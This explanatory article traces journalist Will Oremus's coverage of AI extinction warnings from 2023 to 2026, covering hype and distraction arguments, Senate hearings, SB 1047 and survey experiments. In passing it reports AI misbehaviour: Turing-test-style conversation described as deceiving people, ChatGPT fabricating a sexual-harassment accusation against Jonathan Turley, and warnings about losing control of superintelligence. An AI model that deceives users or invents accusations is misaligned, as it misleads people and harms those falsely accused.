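# Will Oremus on AI hype and warnings of human extinction, 2023 to 2026

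## Will Oremus and the dispute over AI warnings

Will Oremus is an American journalist who has written about technology and society since 2012, for Slate, OneZero, The Washington Post and, since March 2026, The Atlantic. He was at the Post in 2023, when the heads of the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies publicly warned that the technology they were building might cause human extinction. Some critics replied that such warnings made the companies look powerful and so helped them sell their products. Others complained that talk of extinction distracted from the damage AI was already doing. Oremus covered the dispute for general readers, mostly reporting other people's views and occasionally giving his own.

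### Career and the role of news analysis

Oremus came to AI after years of reporting on big technology companies. He took a bachelor's degree in philosophy at Stanford and a master's in politics at Columbia, worked early on at the Palo Alto Daily News, and became Slate's senior technology writer and co-host of its podcast "If Then". Slate's *Recently by Will Oremus* lists 1,635 pieces, the latest from April 2021. The entries for early 2019 are largely about Facebook, Google, Apple and Uber. He was writing about what companies stand to gain from their own announcements well before OpenAI became widely known. One headline from March 2019 was about the "hidden motives" behind Facebook's turn towards privacy.

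Oremus went from Slate to OneZero, the science and technology publication of the blogging platform Medium, where he wrote a weekly newsletter called "Pattern Matching". The Washington Post hired him in May 2021 for "the new role of technology news analysis writer", starting June 21, according to the editors' memo printed in *Washington Post hires Oremus as tech news analysis reporter* (Roush, 2021). He later co-wrote the Tech 202, the Post's technology policy newsletter, with Cristiano Lima-Strong, according to the trade site Talking Biz News. When The Atlantic hired him as a technology reporter, *The Atlantic hires Oremus to cover tech* (Roush, 2026) highlighted his recent Post reporting on the AI industry's drive to scan millions of books.

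Oremus's title at The Washington Post included the word "analysis", which the paper's published standards, as they stood in 2020, defined as "interpretation of the news based on evidence, including data". Analysis could also consider how events might unfold. The paper used "Perspective" for discussion with a point of view and "Opinion" for columns and blogs in the Opinions section, which it kept separate from its newsroom. An analysis writer with evidence could therefore conclude that a company would profit from a rule it was asking for, or that a famous test measured the wrong thing, but arguing for a law because he wanted it passed was a columnist's job.

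News stories carried no label. The Duke Reporters' Lab rated the Post's labelling the most extensive of any outlet it examined, though the students who tested it found the unlabelled stories confusing (Poynter, 2017). The distinction matters to readers of Oremus because his byline can appear both on pieces that weigh the evidence and on pieces that only relay what a senator or a researcher told him.

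Evidence of Oremus's own views has to come from places where he speaks for himself, such as a signed analysis, an interview or a post on his own account. A quotation he selects shows only that he found the speaker worth hearing. The Washington Post's standards required reporters to summarise the people they quoted in ways that were "recognizably fair and accurate", so a persuasive paraphrase may reflect good reporting rather than agreement. Headlines are weaker evidence still, because editors could write or change them. The Tech 202 had two writers, so its judgments are not his alone. The Post also told its staff to post nothing on social media that readers could take for bias or favouritism, so his silence there on a contested question may reflect those rules rather than the lack of a view.

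### The two public warnings of spring 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. They proposed that the labs and outside experts use the time to write shared safety rules.

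The letter's signatories raised concerns ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and they requested policies including legal liability for harm caused by AI and watermarks to identify synthetic content. They were thus asking for action on both existential risk and present harms. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are damage AI systems already do, such as false accusations, bias, fraud, and the use of people's work without their consent.

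Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI firms, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed. The total eventually passed 31,000, though few of the signatories came from the leading labs.

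On May 30, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that put "the risk of extinction from AI" beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of three AI labs signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. Meta's leaders did not sign. Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

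Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) noted that the 22-word May statement hardly had more. The companies' leaders mostly stayed away in March, when the signatories wanted the companies to stop doing something, but signed in May, when nobody had to stop anything. One can read that as a sign that executives will endorse a warning when it requires nothing of them. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, gave Roose a more ordinary reason for the brevity, which could also be right. He said he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about remedies.

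### Who gains, and what gets crowded out

The commercial-benefit argument holds that AI companies gain from warnings about their own products, because calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. The technology columnist Brian Merchant made this argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?*, published on March 31, 2023, two months before the extinction statement. He began by puzzling over why Altman had just said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology he was selling, when most businesses would expect such talk to drive customers away.

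Merchant answered that AI companies sell the very power people fear, so the fear works as advertising. He argued that ordinary users try the product because they have heard it might unravel the world, while large firms, from which he expected OpenAI to earn most of its money, buy it because they fear falling behind competitors that bought first. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that managers in the 1970s and 1980s automated their factories largely out of the same fear, whether or not the machines proved useful.

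The claim that a company gains from fear is separate from the claim that its executives voice fear in order to gain. Evidence about customers and investors can test the first, but sales figures cannot establish the executives' motives. Merchant tried to infer motive from conduct, arguing that people who were truly worried would not attach the product to a search engine that billions can use. Altman defended early release by saying it let his team make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". A frightened person could coherently hold that position, so the conduct is weaker evidence of motive than Merchant supposed.

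A variant of the argument concerns laws instead of sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported speculation by the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz that the campaign about danger might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for rules and then gained a say when legislators wrote them. The feared result is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape rules to suit themselves, often to the disadvantage of smaller rivals. Altman had given grounds for the suspicion two weeks earlier, when he asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry.

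The distraction argument is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms. Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the linguist Emily Bender argued it at length in August 2023, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They pointed to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. Corporate labs, they wrote, put out research that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Laid out in steps, the reasoning goes like this:

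1. The public, legislators and funders have a limited amount of attention and money to spend on the dangers of AI.
2. Warnings of extinction take up a substantial part of it.
3. People whom AI is hurting now therefore get less help than they otherwise would.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. If worry about extinction makes legislators more interested in AI generally, total attention grows and present harms may lose none of it. Hanna and Bender also thought the extinction scenarios were imaginary, but the three steps do not depend on that, because attention to one real danger can take attention away from another.

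In practice critics often ran the two arguments together. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* that the May statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", and went on to say that it distracted the public and regulators from the concrete harms of today. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found the same mixture when they tried to write the distraction argument out as premises. Their version starts from four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

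- more hype and investment;
- technology executives dominating policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
- companies steering public discussion towards the future;
- politicians aiming their bills at AI that does not exist yet.

The argument includes the commercial-benefit argument, about hype and investment, as a premise. The group judged the argument as a whole largely unsupported. Readers may want to bear in mind that Risto Uuk, a member of the group, works at the Future of Life Institute.

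The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms is separate from the claim that they benefit AI companies, since either can be true without the other. If a professor with nothing to sell persuaded a parliament to devote its only AI bill to extinction, present harms would be neglected even though no company had profited. The dispute over the March letter was somewhat similar. Its organisers had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, and the researchers who wrote it objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter served its backers' interests, but her point about active harms would hold even if it didn't. Conversely, if frightened businesses rushed to buy chatbots while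 legislators kept passing laws against deepfakes and biased software, the companies would gain without anyone being distracted from present harms.

Neither claim shows that the danger is unreal. A firm that sells burglar alarms profits from fear of burglary, but burglaries still happen. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers the commercial-benefit argument by saying that executives' schemes have no bearing on what a machine smarter than people would do. The website is a companion to a book arguing that a race to superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The reply is sound, but the commercial benefit still makes an executive's word weaker evidence, and anyone who had relied on it needs other grounds.

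Some critics already held all these views in 2023. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that harms already under way were more urgent, and that the rules industry leaders had proposed would "further cement their power". They also accepted that recent advances might have raised the chance of a future system wiping out humanity, and wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. Hendrycks's priorities were fairly close to theirs. He told Popular Science that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

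### LaMDA and the Turing test, June 2022

Oremus had written sceptically about claims for AI before this dispute. On June 17, 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Post published his analysis of LaMDA, Google's conversational language model. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, and the Post reporter Nitasha Tiku had broken the story the week before. Most specialists scoffed at his claim. Fortune (2022) quoted some of them, including the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who compared Lemoine to the dog that hears a voice from a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

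Oremus used the episode to ask what the Turing test measures. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is the person. People came to treat a machine's passing the test as a mark of intelligence, but Oremus wrote when sharing the article on Twitter that it should count as "a red flag instead of an achievement".

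One might think so because a machine wins the game only by producing a false belief in somebody's mind. A program that talks plausibly about its feelings scores as well as one that has feelings, if such a program is possible. Engineers who build towards the test are therefore building something good at deceiving people, and the people who talk to it outside the laboratory have not agreed to play. LaMDA had not taken the test in Turing's three-way form, which researchers first showed a machine passing only in 2025. Lemoine also knew all along that he was talking to a program, but he was convinced anyway, which if anything makes the worry stronger.

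So Oremus was sceptical about what fluent conversation proves. That view was compatible with LaMDA being capable, and the deception he had in mind gets worse as the systems get better. In the same thread he recommended an opinion piece by Mitchell and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, both formerly of Google, who had cautioned the company two years earlier that people might take its AI for sentient. He wrote that Google had fired them and that their warning had now "come true". He was siding with two researchers who had raised an alarm about a present harm from AI.

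He also posted a few of that week's articles that he called his favourites, quoting a line from each. Jeremy Kahn had written in Fortune that the Turing test "is fundamentally about deception", and Khari Johnson had written in Wired that people who hunt for ghosts in the machine will be distracted from "the real-world issues that plague AI right now". Johnson's point is nearly the same as the distraction argument made a year later, but it concerns sentience rather than extinction. Calling an article a favourite is better evidence of Oremus's own view than quoting a source in a news story, but the sentence is Johnson's, and Oremus did not say he agreed with it.

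## 2023: the Senate hearing and the case for attending to present harms

Oremus made the distraction argument in his own words on May 19, 2023, in an interview with On the Media, a radio programme from the New York station WNYC. Three days earlier, Altman had asked a Senate subcommittee to regulate his industry. The pause letter was nearly two months old, but the Center for AI Safety did not publish the extinction statement until May 30, so Oremus was not responding to it.

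### The hearing of May 16

Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticising current AI. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the script.

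According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal then listed harms that he said people had already seen, including disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women, impersonation fraud and deepfakes. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access, and be liable for the harm they cause.

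Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). Montgomery preferred rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses. Marcus warned that outsiders would use persuasive lies to sway elections, on a scale people had never seen. Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham discussed creating a national AI regulator, and Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023), a law firm's summary, notes that Altman supported the idea too.

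### What Oremus told On the Media

In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, Oremus told the host, Brooke Gladstone, that senators had treated Altman like an independent expert who had come to educate them. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* also described the questioning as polite, unlike earlier hearings with social media executives. Oremus objected that Altman was not independent. Altman had offered himself as an ally against the worst outcomes, he said, but "Altman's the one who's building it", and his company had forced Google and Microsoft to respond with their own chatbots when it released ChatGPT.

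Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana had asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. Gladstone compared this to asking a fox to guard a henhouse. Oremus jokingly wondered whether it was still regulatory capture if "they just hand you the keys to the regulations". Although Kennedy had only asked a question, the joke reflected a real worry about regulatory capture.

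Oremus then described two sets of concerns about AI. One, which he said people sometimes call "AI safety", is that a future system might become too smart, go rogue and kill everyone. The other, "AI ethics", is that people might misuse AI tools and that the tools might deceive people. More bluntly, he contrasted the fear that AI will get too smart with the fear that today's AI is "too dumb" and that people will overestimate it. His example was medical advice. Someone who searches the web for symptoms can see which site an answer comes from and discount it accordingly, but a patient who asks a chatbot can't tell whether its answer comes from WebMD or a quack's blog.

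Oremus said that the hearing had concentrated on the speculative dangers, which was probably an overstatement. WorkLife (2023) reported that lawmakers took turns raising data privacy, election manipulation, copyright and job losses. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from the office of the subcommittee's senior Republican, is mainly about elections and company liability. Some of these harms lay in the future, and The Christian Science Monitor found senators keen to avert "problems that haven't yet occurred". But worries about faked election messages are worries about misuse and deception, which Oremus had just classed under ethics. Altman mostly avoided specifics when senators pressed him on his worst fear.

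Oremus was on firmer ground about the rules that Altman did not want. He gave Gladstone three examples:

- **Copyright.** Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee asked whether a company could train a model on Garth Brooks's music and produce imitations without paying him royalties. Oremus said that Altman played the concern down and did not mention that AI companies had already trained models on copyrighted work without consent.
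- **Training data.** Marcus wanted companies to disclose their data sources so that researchers could look for bias. Oremus said OpenAI did not support this and Altman sidestepped it.
- **Liability.** If a chatbot's bad medical or financial advice ruins or kills someone, its maker might have to pay. By Oremus's account, Altman did not think AI companies should be liable when their models steer people wrong.

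This criticism does not depend on whether Altman was sincere. An executive can fear future AI and still prefer not to be held responsible for the mistakes of present AI. Oremus added a way to check the usual complaint about Altman's testimony, by comparing the regulation Altman invited with the regulation he avoided.

Gladstone called the hearing one of the best AI marketing campaigns ever. "Right," Oremus replied, and described coverage that presented Altman's technology as capable of destroying the world and Altman as there to help prevent it. "That's a hero pose for him," he said. Oremus was accepting the argument that Altman benefited commercially, at least in reputation, though "marketing" was Gladstone's word. He did not say that Altman had invented or exaggerated the danger for that benefit.

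He also conceded that, six months after ChatGPT's release, it "would be foolish" to claim that a very smart AI could never do serious harm. But he made the distraction argument without hedging, saying that the more people focused on how smart AI might become, the less they would focus on "all the ways it falls short today". He thought the timing mattered because almost every industry was looking for a use for AI, and some firms might lay off staff and put software in charge of their work. BuzzFeed and CNET had both told him that their investments in AI had nothing to do with their layoffs, but he said that anyone who considered the two together could see the replacement happening. The timing of the layoffs is suggestive, though companies in what he called a "difficult financial period" might have cut those jobs anyway.

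His last complaint was that the subcommittee had not invited the members of Google's ethical AI team who had co-written an early paper on the dangers of large language models. He said that lawmakers had heard from "the industry folks" instead, which was a little unfair to Marcus. According to a summary on Stanford Law School's website, a Senate committee three floors up in the same building was holding another AI hearing at the same time, with testimony from a law professor, a government data scientist and an AI researcher. Altman's hearing got the attention, which fits Oremus's advice to news audiences to be wary of the hero narrative and listen to other people as well.

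WNYC summarised the interview in one line, saying that speculative fears "are obscuring current issues". Oremus did not use those words, but he made a similar, more tentative claim in a social media post about the interview. He wrote that focusing on long-term risks "risks exacerbating the more immediate risks", by which he meant AI "gets entrusted with tasks for which it's too dumb". His version also suggests a different mechanism. Attention may be scarce, so that one danger crowds out another, but people who keep hearing how clever AI will become may also start to trust it with work it can't yet do. Oremus did not spell out the second possibility, but it fits his remark that people would overestimate AI's intelligence.

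### The harms he was reporting that spring

On April 5, Oremus and Pranshu Verma reported in the Post that ChatGPT had falsely accused Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, of sexual harassment. Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, had asked it for examples of sexual harassment at law schools. It named Turley, described an incident on a class trip to Alaska, and cited a 2018 Washington Post article. The article did not exist, and Turley had never taken students to Alaska or been accused of harassment, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT falsely accuses law prof of sexual harassment; is libel suit possible?* also reported. OpenAI appeared to fix the fault within days, since ChatGPT stopped naming him in reply to the same prompt. The case is a good example of misplaced trust, and it makes the argument about liability concrete because a real person was falsely accused and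 it was unclear whom he could sue.

In May, Oremus wrote about Chris Cowell, a software developer in Portland, Oregon, who had spent more than a year writing a technical manual called *Automating DevOps with GitLab CI/CD Pipelines*. Three weeks before its release, another book with the same title appeared on Amazon under the name Marie Karpos, about whom nobody could find any information. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 590* describes the rival book as apparently the work of ChatGPT. The database's editors add that the imitator may have taken the title and description from Amazon's pre-order page. ChatGPT only had to be fast and cheap to cause this harm, not especially good at writing technical manuals.

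His June story covered the cost of running chatbots. Altman had put the computing cost of a single ChatGPT conversation at a few cents, which adds up to a lot of money across 100 million users. Oremus asked OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic about their costs, but none would discuss them. In Marketplace's *Costs of AI spur quest for a cheaper chatbot* (2023), he explained that a company losing money on every conversation will try to make its free product cheaper before improving it. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, produced fewer falsehoods than the earlier model, but users of the free version of ChatGPT did not get it.

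He told Marketplace that the biggest short-term effect of the high costs was probably that companies had to concentrate on saving money "instead of being focused fully on" misinformation and damaging falsehoods about people. A month earlier, he had said that talk of superintelligence drew attention from AI's present faults. The two explanations are compatible, since the earlier one was about the public and legislators rather than engineering budgets. But the budgets may well have mattered more for a person in Turley's position.

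Oremus's remarks about Altman's hero pose are his clearest known statement from 2023 about what companies gain from warning of danger. He is not known to have commented in his own voice on the extinction statement or on OpenAI's leadership crisis that November, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Oremus stated the trade-off as a fact, but in 2023 hardly anybody had tested it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments on 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 3,000 people split equally between the United States and Britain that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

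The two political scientists divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

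The existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, these readers' concern about immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how their ratings of that concern changed. The last column corrects for the large number of comparisons the researchers made, and values below 0.05 are by convention statistically significant.

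| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
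| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but this result narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The only clearly significant change was in the opposite direction. Participants in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

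This is good evidence that, at least in the short run, a frightening article about extinction does not make its readers stop caring about bias or fraud. Hoes drew a careful conclusion for the University of Zurich, that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, went further, saying the study showed that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

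The experiments cannot show that much, because participants can rate every danger ten out of ten, while a Senate subcommittee has limited time. On May 16 it had three witnesses, and a question about one danger used time that a senator could have spent on another. Public concern is also only one influence on how senators use that time. The chair chooses witnesses, lobbyists and staff suggest questions, and a senator whose voters all worry about biased software may still ask a famous executive about his worst fear because the answer will make the news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make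 documented harms less visible.

A single hearing is not a fair test of the argument either, because legislators can hold more of them. Blumenthal called this one the first in a series. If warnings like Altman's led the Senate to hold six hearings instead of one, senators could spend half as much time on present harms in each and still spend much more time on them in total.

Evidence about what institutions did is therefore more useful here, though rougher. Swoboda and colleagues pointed to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. They also cited an analysis from that year of five indicators: new policies, Google searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on present harms, grants to their organisations, and the parallel with environmentalism. The followings seemed to grow faster once extinction was in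 the news. DAIR, whose researchers were among the sharpest critics of the extinction warnings, received $1.1 million over two years from the Ford Foundation in August 2023, after $1 million over three years in 2021.

The search data were less clear. The analysis used a simple statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, and most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Copyright was an exception, with searches falling modestly as interest in existential risk rose. This offers only weak support for Oremus, who had complained that Altman played copyright down, because people search for "copyright" for many reasons, most of them unconnected with AI.

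Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for his side. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and one with harms to democracy, civil rights and equality. The organisers said that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle the other harms. That's reasonable, since extinction would affect every country, but present harms still got only a small share of a prominent agenda.

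These indicators can't show what would have happened if nobody had warned of extinction. ChatGPT made people more interested in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms could have gained attention, but less than they would have without the warnings. Foundations may also have decided on their grants months before announcing them. Together with the experiments, the indicators make a large loss of attention unlikely, but a smaller loss is still possible, especially where an agenda has room for only a few issues.

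These results are less informative about the other mechanism in Oremus's post, in which talk of brilliant future machines leads people to trust mediocre present ones. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, but they did not ask whether those people would then trust a chatbot's advice about their symptoms.

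## 2024 to 2026: AI policy, safety warnings and who gains from them

After 2023, Oremus covered AI as one subject among several. He returned to public radio on February 2, 2024 to discuss another Senate hearing, this time on children's safety online, where senators of both parties "grilled" technology executives, according to WNYC's summary. By May 2025 he was writing the Post's Tech Brief newsletter and described his beat as "online speech and tech policy". When The Atlantic hired him, Roush also highlighted his profile of a police officer jailed for a month over a meme about Charlie Kirk, and his reporting on conspiracy theories after a hurricane in North Carolina. These stories concern harm that had already happened, but so does most news reporting, so they aren't evidence of his view of extinction.

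### SB 1047 and regulatory capture

One of the main American fights over AI safety law in 2024 was about SB 1047, a California bill. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to make AI companies test their models for dangers and to protect employees who reported problems. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Oremus is not known to have commented on it.

Large AI companies opposed SB 1047, which is evidence against the claim that they warn of danger in pursuit of regulatory capture. Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters as part of their opposition, Local News Matters (2024) reported. Opponents complained that the cost of compliance could cripple start-ups, which a large firm seeking regulatory capture would have seen as an advantage. OpenAI also opposed the bill. Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both signed the extinction statement the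 year before.

SB 1047 had a mixed group of supporters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson broke with OpenAI, his former employer, to back the bill in *In Support of SB 1047*, and listed Hinton, Bengio and Musk as fellow supporters. Anthropic said only that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. Part of the bill's origin was almost accidental and hardly resembled a corporate plan. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a woman who had agreed to explain AI risk to a state senator worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office. Alexander had a personal connection only to that part of the story.

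Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, also criticized the companies, but for a different reason. He complained that they claimed to support safety while trying to kill a modest safety bill. His charge of hypocrisy is hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, because a firm that wants strict rules would not normally lobby to defeat them. It might do so if it disliked California's rules and hoped to write the national ones.

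### The hands-off hearing and the ban on state laws

Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, two years after he had asked a different Senate panel to regulate his industry. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened the hearing. Oremus posted on Bluesky that Cruz was calling for "a hands-off approach", and quoted him as saying that the country could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation. Oremus called the hearing significant, but he did not say whether he agreed with Cruz or mention Altman's 2023 request.

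Three days later the House Energy and Commerce Committee published its part of a large budget bill. It included sweeping preemption, meaning that federal law would override state laws. On the day the committee took up the text, Oremus wrote that Republicans had "slipped into" the bill a provision that would "nullify all state-level AI laws" and ban new ones for ten years. He added that consumer advocates and Democrats were furious, and linked to his newsletter on the subject.

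"Slipped" is the closest either post comes to stating Oremus's own judgment, and it was a fair word. The clause surprised people who follow the industry for a living, according to Fortune (2025). The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* recounted that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was surprised to learn of it after the House had passed the bill, and then declared herself "adamantly OPPOSED". The fury in Oremus's post was other people's. Neither post mentions extinction, safety researchers or the companies' motives. Even open opposition to the provision would not have placed him in either camp of the 2023 dispute, because a ban on state AI laws would have blocked both a law against biased hiring software and another bill like SB 1047.

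The committee approved its text on May 14, according to the Center for American Progress. Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported that the full House then passed the bill 215–214 with the ban intact. In the Senate, the bill was moving under a special budget procedure, and a Senate rule requires everything in such a bill to deal mainly with the budget. John Cornyn, a Republican from Cruz's state, doubted that the ban would qualify. Cruz worked to keep it in, and a compromise would have shortened it from ten years to five. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

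*Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* (Bellan and Zeff, 2025) listed Altman among the ban's supporters, along with the weapons maker Palmer Luckey and the investor Marc Andreessen. The supporters argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would stifle American innovation during a race with China. In 2023 Altman had suggested federal licences for powerful models and supported a national regulator. The two positions can be reconciled, since a single national licence would also avoid a patchwork. But the House provision removed state rules without replacing them with national ones, so Altman was supporting a period of up to ten years in which AI companies might face very few AI-specific rules.

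This counts against the theory of regulatory capture, at least in its usual form, because a ban on state rules spares small firms as well as large ones, whereas an expensive licence keeps small rivals out. It does suggest that Altman's support for regulation depended partly on the kind proposed, although he may just have changed his mind. In 2023 Oremus compared the rules Altman invited with the ones he avoided, but he is not known to have compared the two years.

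Amodei and Altman both signed the extinction statement, but Bellan and Zeff list Amodei among the critics of the ban. Anyone who argues that "the AI companies" issue warnings to get a particular kind of law has to explain why Amodei and Altman wanted opposite things from Congress.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, about five months after The Atlantic announced Oremus's hiring, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives", and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported his complaint that they were preoccupied with beating each other.

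Oremus is not known to have written or spoken publicly about the resignation or the argument over motives that followed. He is also not known to have expressed sympathy for fears of extinction, or taken back what he told On the Media, in 2024 or later.

Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had been making Coxon's point for years. Coxon's post still drew more than 110 million views in about a day, partly because of Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science team. Hubinger publicly supported Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found that most people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible communications blunder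 or calculated fear marketing.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and be made safe, then said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. He was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce that risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, Thompson (2026) counted dozens of politicians calling for new safety rules. Days later, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies and governments to work together to "pace" the most advanced systems and to let in more outside observers.

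Some people already suspected that all this served the companies. In June the blog Observational Epidemiology (2026) had quoted an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport, who accused AI companies of "doom trolling". Discussing an Anthropic report that seemed to favour a slowdown, Newport pointed out that the company wanted one only "if it were possible", and would otherwise keep pace with its least cautious competitors. The most thorough reply came on October 15, when Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, addressed the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture and called them all "clearly false".

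The dispute is easier to judge if readers ask separately whether the people giving the warnings believe them, whether the warnings make money, and whether the warnings are true.

### Belief and motive

Coxon expected people to doubt him. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026). He added that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but tone down their language for the press. He left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had nothing to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

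Giving up that much money is good evidence that Coxon was afraid. It is weaker evidence that his former bosses, who kept their shares, were afraid too, and we have only his account of the private conversations in which they said so. Alexander cited the earlier case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

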